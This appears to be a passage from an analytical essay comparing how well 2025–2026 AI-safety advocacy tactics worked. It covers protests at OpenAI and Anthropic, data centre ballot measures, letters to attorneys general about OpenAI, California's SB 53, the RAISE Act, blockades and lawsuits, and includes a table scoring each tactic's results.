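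On 20 October Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, organised a walkout in 50 American cities to call for a freeze on AI development while Congress wrote rules. Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Their concerns varied, and some of their signs were about data centres' use of water.

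Over 100 people protested outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Some wanted Anthropic and its competitors to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that the police arrested about four people. The share sale was the largest on record and went ahead as planned. None of these protests is known to have won a concession from a company.

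Voters had more success with data centres. By 4 November, Americans had voted on 47 local and state data centre measures and favoured tighter limits in 46 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026). The next day OpenAI promised to pay for electricity and infrastructure at its future data centres. The promise was voluntary and covered only sites that OpenAI would both own and operate. A company would need more than a day to prepare such a plan, so the November results alone can't explain it, but months of local opposition might.

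These votes mostly concerned local costs, not the risk of losing control of AI. They matter for the comparison because they threatened the permission the companies needed to build. A rally outside an office threatens nothing comparable unless politicians or customers respond to it.

OpenAI also treated legislation as a serious threat. Chief executives rarely contact a governor about a protest, but Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that Altman tried to speak with Newsom in the week before California's legislature passed SB 1119, a bill on how chatbots interact with children.

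### The results side by side

The comparison below scores the main campaigns on the same measures. It groups the 2025 hunger strikes, PauseAI's protest and the 2026 marches because their results were similar.

| | Letters about OpenAI | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Marches and hunger strikes | Blockades and occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession won | Nonprofit control and a mission-only rule for safety decisions | Public safety frameworks and incident reports | Similar duties and faster incident reports | None known | None known |
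| Binding? | Yes, but with no set penalty | Yes, with fines | Yes, from 2027, with fines | No | No |
| Companies covered | OpenAI | Large developers | Large developers | Any the protesters choose | Any the protesters choose |
| Main cost to advocates | Legal work | Two years of lobbying | Lobbying in a second state | Time, and strikers' health | Arrests and jail |
| Time taken | Six months from the April letter | 19 months from SB 1047's introduction to signature | About nine months to signature | No result yet | No result yet |
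| Backlash | Subpoenas from OpenAI | Industry lobbying and federal challenges | The same, and campaign spending against a sponsor | Little known | Prosecution, and perhaps lost sympathy |
| Evidence that advocates caused the result | Weak to moderate | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | None | None |

The letters look fast partly because of the date from which they are timed. Public Citizen first wrote to Bonta in January 2024, 21 months before the agreements, and measured from then, the letters took longer than SB 53. The later groups joined when OpenAI needed a decision within months, a deadline that advocates cannot usually arrange.

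The letters were also the most successful legal move so far, so comparing them with an average protest would be unfair. Comparing failures with each other is more informative. A rejected brief takes up lawyers' time, supporters of AB 501 lost a few weeks, and someone went to jail over a failed blockade.

The table cannot show slow changes in public opinion, the effect most protesters hope for. If the marches of 2026 contribute to a federal law in 2028, they will deserve a higher score. But a tactic whose benefits always lie in the future is hard to evaluate. Groups that rely on protest could at least measure whether people who hear about a protest become more supportive.

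### How the tactics depended on one another

Less than a year apart, PauseAI and the Midas Project each accused a developer of releasing a model without keeping its own safety promises. PauseAI could cite only a voluntary pledge, while the Midas Project could cite SB 53, which had turned such promises into legal duties. Advocates had to get that law through the legislature before anyone could complain under it.

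The letters about OpenAI also relied on legislation, but on much older laws. In the Blue Cross case, the threat of a new law and the use of an existing one had worked together.

Public attention may make officials bolder, as Whitmer thought it had in the OpenAI reviews. It can also affect how a company carries out its obligations. OpenAI's nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano several weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, and *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a publicity move during an uproar over safety. If so, the agreement forced OpenAI to appoint somebody, and public anger may have influenced whom it chose.

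Some organisations now combine protests with lawsuits. Twenty-three days after Irreplaceable's walkout, the Irreplaceable Education Fund joined three other nonprofits in suing five AI companies. Their lawsuit and the protest outside Anthropic a week later both targeted AI systems that improve themselves. Protests can show politicians that people care about the issue. Lawsuits can also oblige the companies to answer, though that obligation ends if a judge dismisses the case.

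The tactics can also interfere with each other. OpenAI used Encode's part in Musk's case to demand Encode's documents about SB 53. A group that lobbies and litigates at the same time may have to protect its legislative work from opposing lawyers. Blockades could hurt groups that want officials to listen, because a company can try to associate all its critics with the few who break the law.

### Advocates chose where to fight

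The letters' better record overstates what legal pressure can do in general. Advocates wrote about OpenAI because charity law already favoured them and the company needed approval from two officials who already had authority over it. Protesters tend to demand things that have no legal support, such as a halt to all AI development. If the two groups had swapped demands, their results might well have been different.

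Hunt's attempt to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii suggests that the choice of demand matters. Without a favourable law, going to court achieved no more than the hunger strikes did. Appeals to attorneys general can also fail. Bonta's office was willing to bargain with OpenAI but refused to join Musk's lawsuit.

Selection also affects the record of legislation. SB 53 passed after its sponsor had seen why Newsom rejected SB 1047 and had adopted recommendations from the governor's experts. AB 501 would have banned conversion completely, and it lasted ten days. If advocates had asked Bonta and Jennings only for a complete ban, they might have done no better.

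The nonprofits' lawsuit of November 2026 should provide a fairer test of litigation against protest, because it asks a court for much the same halt that protesters have been demanding. If the judge dismisses it at the start, the nonprofits will have spent far more than the marchers and also failed to get a halt. If it reaches discovery, they may obtain evidence that no march could produce, even if the judge never orders a halt.
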